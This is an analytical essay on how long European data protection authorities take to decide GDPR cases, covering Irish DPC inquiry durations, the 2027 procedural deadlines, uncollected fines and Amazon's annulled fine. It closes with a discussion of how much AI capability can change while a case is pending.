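European data protection authorities report that a case takes them about eight months on average, and about 4.5 months in countries where national law already sets deadlines, according to PPC Land. These figures are self-reported and probably mix simple complaints with large investigations. Many complaints never lead to a contested decision. The Data Protection Commission (2023) reported that 83% of the cross-border complaints it had concluded as lead authority by April 2023 ended in an amicable resolution. Of the complaints still open, 22% could not be concluded until a larger inquiry ended.

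Those inquiries are much slower. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a list of all its fines up to April 2026, gives most cases a number that appears to include the year and month the inquiry opened. WhatsApp's number, for instance, indicates December 2018, which is when that inquiry opened. Ten of the 13 entries for large technology companies have such a number.

| Case | Opened | Final decision | Months | Fine in April 2026 |
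|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, leaked Facebook dataset | April 2021 | November 2022 | 19 | Under appeal |
| Twitter, data breach | January 2019 | December 2020 | 23 | Paid |
| Instagram, children's data | July 2020 | September 2022 | 26 | Under appeal |
| WhatsApp, information for users | December 2018 | August 2021 | 32 | Under appeal |
| Meta, transfers to the US | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 | Under appeal |
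| Facebook, data breaches | November 2018 | March 2022 | 40 | Paid |
| TikTok, transfers to China | September 2021 | April 2025 | 43 | Under appeal |
| Facebook and Instagram, advertising | May 2018 | December 2022 | 55 | Under appeal |
| WhatsApp, service improvement | May 2018 | January 2023 | 56 | Under appeal |
| Meta, security failures | October 2018 | December 2024 | 74 | Under appeal |

The median is about three years and the mean is 40 months. Both understate the wait, because they leave out inquiries that are still open and count only from when the DPC opened the inquiry, which can be long after somebody complained. For example, the complaints behind Google's €403 million fine of September 2026 dated back to 2018, but the DPC didn't open its inquiry into the company's use of location data until 2020, according to Duball in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location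 data inquiry*.

### Where the time goes

Cases spend most of the time before a decision with the lead authority. In WhatsApp's case, the dispute with other authorities took only eight of the 32 months before the decision. Court appeals have taken even longer. By April 2026, WhatsApp's fine had been under appeal for 56 months.

Objections from other countries' authorities and well-paid corporate lawyers can't fully explain why cases take so long at the lead authority. In December 2025, the DPC fined the University of Limerick €98,000 in a case whose number suggests it began in July 2019, 77 months earlier. That is longer than any case in the table, although the DPC had no other country's authority to consult about an Irish university. Yet the DPC finished two inquiries into Tusla, Ireland's child and family agency, in about half a year each. It can evidently work quickly, so a case's place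 in the queue probably matters a great deal.

Norway's authority, which won the urgent ban on Meta's advertising in 189 days, took 2,453 days over a case against the advertising technology company Xandr about data from the dating app Grindr. Rijo (2026), in *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine*, found three periods with no recorded steps, totaling 1,702 days, or 69% of the case. Staff may have done unrecorded work in those periods, but the decision doesn't explain the gaps. The authority reduced the fine because of the delay.

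### The deadlines that start in 2027

EU lawmakers responded to these delays with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025), which sets time limits for cross-border GDPR cases. A complaint that raises difficult questions will go through these steps:

1. The authority that receives the complaint has six weeks to pass it to the presumed lead authority, which has another six weeks to confirm that it is competent. (Austria took 22 months to pass on the complaint about VRT's cookie banners.)
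2. Within three months of confirming its competence, the lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues. They have four weeks to comment.
3. The lead authority must circulate a draft decision within 15 months of confirming its competence. It can extend this once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex.
4. If nobody objects to the draft, the lead authority has one month to adopt it after the period for objections ends. If somebody objects, it has three months to revise the draft or refer the dispute to the EDPB.
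5. The EDPB has four weeks to check the file and can give the parties up to two weeks to respond. Its existing time limits for a vote then apply.

Without an extension or an objection, a case could take about 20 months from complaint to final decision. With a full extension and a dispute, it could take about 38 months, or longer if the lead authority revised its draft first. A case that used all the permitted time would last about as long as the typical Irish case in the table. Even the draft decision in the WhatsApp case, which took two years, would have met the extended limit.

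In simple cases, authorities have 12 months to produce the draft, plus two more if national procedure requires them. PPC Land reports that the European Parliament had wanted three months for simple cases and nine for complex ones. Authorities already average eight months, so a 12-month limit could encourage some to slow down. The average is shorter in countries with deadlines, which suggests that deadlines help, though those countries may also have easier cases.

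The summary of key issues is an improvement because it will let other authorities question the scope of an investigation after a few months, instead of having to wait for a draft decision. If the authorities can't agree on the scope of a complaint-based case, the lead authority has to ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision. But the other authorities mostly lose the right to object to the scope later, so one that overlooks a gap in the summary may have to accept it in the final decision.

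In *EU pledged to improve GDPR cooperation*, noyb warned during the negotiations that the new rules would make procedures slower and easier to challenge. The final text partly addresses the risk of challenges, because companies can't claim rights under the rules on how authorities seek consensus. A late decision also remains valid, which protects complainants from losing a case because an authority was slow but weakens the deadlines. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a court will take a missed deadline into account if a complainant sues an authority for failing to handle the complaint. The complainant still has to bring that case, usually in the authority's own country.

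A missed deadline can also make it easier for another authority to act. If the lead authority extends the 15-month deadline and then misses the new one, any authority that had warned of a need to act may impose a temporary measure in its own country, and the law will presume that the measure is urgent. Oddly, the wording gives this presumption only after an extension. If the lead authority let the 15 months pass without extending them, other authorities would have to rely on the other routes to an urgent measure.

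The Regulation also doesn't specify when the 15 months start for investigations that an authority opens on its own initiative. It covers these investigations, but the period starts when the lead authority confirms its competence, a step that the Regulation ties to the receipt of a complaint. This could matter for AI, because regulators often learn about a new model from the news.

The time limits will apply only to complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027, so they won't cover the DPC's inquiries into X and Grok. In *EU to make GDPR Procedures unworkable*, noyb predicted that deadlines would first take effect in 2030. Under the final text, a draft decision on a complaint made in early April 2027 could be due by late September 2028, or a year later with an extension.

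The Regulation doesn't set a time limit for the courts, cover the DPC's voluntary talks with companies, or give any authority more staff. From 2027 the EDPB will have to publish the average duration of concluded cases, but hundreds of quick settlements can keep that average low even if one inquiry takes six years. Publishing the median duration and that of the slowest tenth of cases, separately for the investigation, dispute and court stages, would be much more informative.

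### Why so few Irish fines have been paid

The DPC can't collect a fine until a court confirms it. If the company doesn't appeal, the DPC has to apply to the Circuit Court for confirmation. If the company does appeal, it owes nothing until the appeal ends. Once a court has confirmed the fine, the DPC sends a payment notice and the company has 28 days to pay.

Companies have paid less than 1% of the Irish fines, and the share has fallen since 2024. At the end of October 2024, the DPC had collected €19.9 million of €3.26 billion, according to The Journal (2024), which matches noyb's figure of 0.6%. By April 2026 it had collected about €20 million of €4.04 billion, or 0.5%. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put total fines at about €4.5 billion after the Google fine, which makes the share about 0.4%.

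These percentages mostly reflect pending appeals rather than refusals to pay. In April 2026, fines under appeal made up 99.5% of the total, two fines worth €127,500 still needed confirmation, and the DPC listed no other unpaid fine. Clearview ignored its fines, whereas Meta and Twitter paid the ones they did not contest. But those two payments came to only €17.45 million, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if it lost an appeal over €1.2 billion.

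Press figures for the fines collected each year by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) are misleading. TheStory.ie (2026) reports that the DPC had received less than 10% of the fines it imposed in 2020, but the DPC's list marks all six of those fines as collected. The yearly figures probably show how much money arrived each year, regardless of when the DPC imposed the fines.

A company gains from an appeal even if it loses. If it can earn 3% a year on its money and owes no interest on the fine, a five-year delay cuts the real cost by about 14%. On a €500 million fine, the saving is about €69 million, far more than the lawyers are likely to cost.

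Announced totals are therefore a poor guide to what companies have paid. According to McCann FitzGerald, TikTok's €530 million fine made up 46% of the value of all fines that authorities in EU countries issued in 2025. That fine was under appeal by April 2026.

### Amazon's annulled fine

Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over its personalised advertising, a record at the time. It had opened the investigation in 2019 after a complaint in France, according to Paperjam. A Luxembourg tribunal upheld the decision in March 2025, but the higher Administrative Court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026.

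The court agreed with the CNPD that Amazon had broken the GDPR by relying on its legitimate interest for this advertising and by not informing people properly. It set aside the fine because, after the CNPD's decision, the EU's Court of Justice had clarified that an authority must establish that the company was at least negligent. The CNPD had not examined this sufficiently and now has to reconsider the penalty (CNPD (2026)). According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the court also found that the CNPD had not properly assessed whether the fine was proportionate.

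The CNPD had also ordered Amazon to change its practices, and Amazon did so before the court's hearing. Amazon's users therefore got the main benefit of the case, even though Amazon has paid no fine. The deterrent effect is much weaker, because other companies can see that seven years after the investigation opened, Amazon has only had to pay legal fees and change its advertising.

If the CNPD imposes a new fine, Amazon can presumably appeal again.

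### Does taking longer make a decision stronger?

A regulator might argue that a long procedure gives the company a fair hearing, which makes the decision more likely to survive an appeal. The Amazon case supports this in part. Two courts upheld the CNPD's findings about the advertising, so its investigation was evidently sound. Its analysis of fault was inadequate, but more months of work in 2021 might not have helped, because the Court of Justice had not yet clarified the requirement. The long appeal made the fine more vulnerable by giving the law time to change.

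Delay was also the problem in Italy, where the court annulled OpenAI's fine because the Garante had not finished before the case should have moved to Ireland. In the Xandr case, Norway's authority reduced its own fine. Taking longer did not make any of these three penalties stronger.

A fair hearing doesn't need years. Under the new Regulation, a company has three to six weeks to answer the lead authority's preliminary findings, and the same again if a revised draft raises something new. That is 12 weeks at most in a procedure that may last three years. The rest of the time goes to collecting evidence, writing, consulting other authorities and waiting for someone to start work on the case. Unlike collecting evidence, waiting can't make a decision stronger.

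Ireland should eventually provide a better test of whether long investigations lead to fines that survive appeal. All 11 contested fines against large technology companies on the DPC's list were still under appeal in April 2026. If most survive, the DPC could reasonably argue that its long investigations were worth it.

### How much AI can change during a case

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and most of its tasks involve software. If the trend continued, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months.

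| Delay | What took or may take this long | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | X's main restrictions on Grok, after Ofcom's first contact | 0.1 | 1.06 times |
| 189 days | The European ban on Meta's advertising, after Norway's request | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 15 months | A draft decision under the new Regulation | 4.2 | 18 times |
| 23 months | The DPC's inquiry into Twitter | 6.4 | 84 times |
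| 27 months | A draft decision with a full extension | 7.5 | 181 times |

If an authority opens a case about an AI agent that can handle one-hour tasks, the best agents could handle 18-hour tasks by the time a draft is due 15 months later. The authority would then be assessing safeguards designed for a much less capable product.

The calculation has serious limits. The trend may slow down or speed up, and a small error in the doubling time becomes large over 27 months. Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model that handles tasks 18 times as long isn't 18 times as dangerous, and it may have better safeguards. But a modest improvement could let a model finish an attack that its predecessor couldn't.

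An authority can also write an order that covers later models. An order not to train on private messages, for example, remains just as useful when the company replaces its model. Canada's findings about the data behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are still relevant for the same reason. An order to add a particular filter to a particular model becomes obsolete much sooner. Delay therefore does the most damage when the decision depends on what the model can do, for example whether its safeguards are adequate.

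### What can wait and what can't

Regulators can delay a fine for past conduct longer than they can delay other measures. The DPC's Google inquiry covered conduct between May 2018 and February 2020, so a decision in 2022 would have come too late to protect anyone from that conduct. But delay makes evidence harder to find and leaves other companies without a ruling to guide them.

The harm from a continuing practice grows each month. People complained about Meta's behavioural advertising in May 2018, about 66 months before the DPC banned it in November 2023. An early order to stop would have helped them more than a larger fine at the end.

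Regulators have a firmer deadline for stopping training, because a later ban can't remove what the model has learned. A decision made a week after training ends helps little more than one made a year after, although either can still protect people from the next training run. Meta sent its revised plans to the DPC in February 2025 and began training in late May, so a 15-month limit would not have helped anyone who wanted to stop it.

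A severe incident can be over before any authority has opened an investigation. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Even the Garante's order against DeepSeek took two days, and the Garante already knew which product to investigate. An authority can reduce this kind of risk only in advance, by checking how a company contains its agents and whether it can shut them down. If a later investigation took three years, the company would probably have replaced both the model and the test environment long before the ruling.
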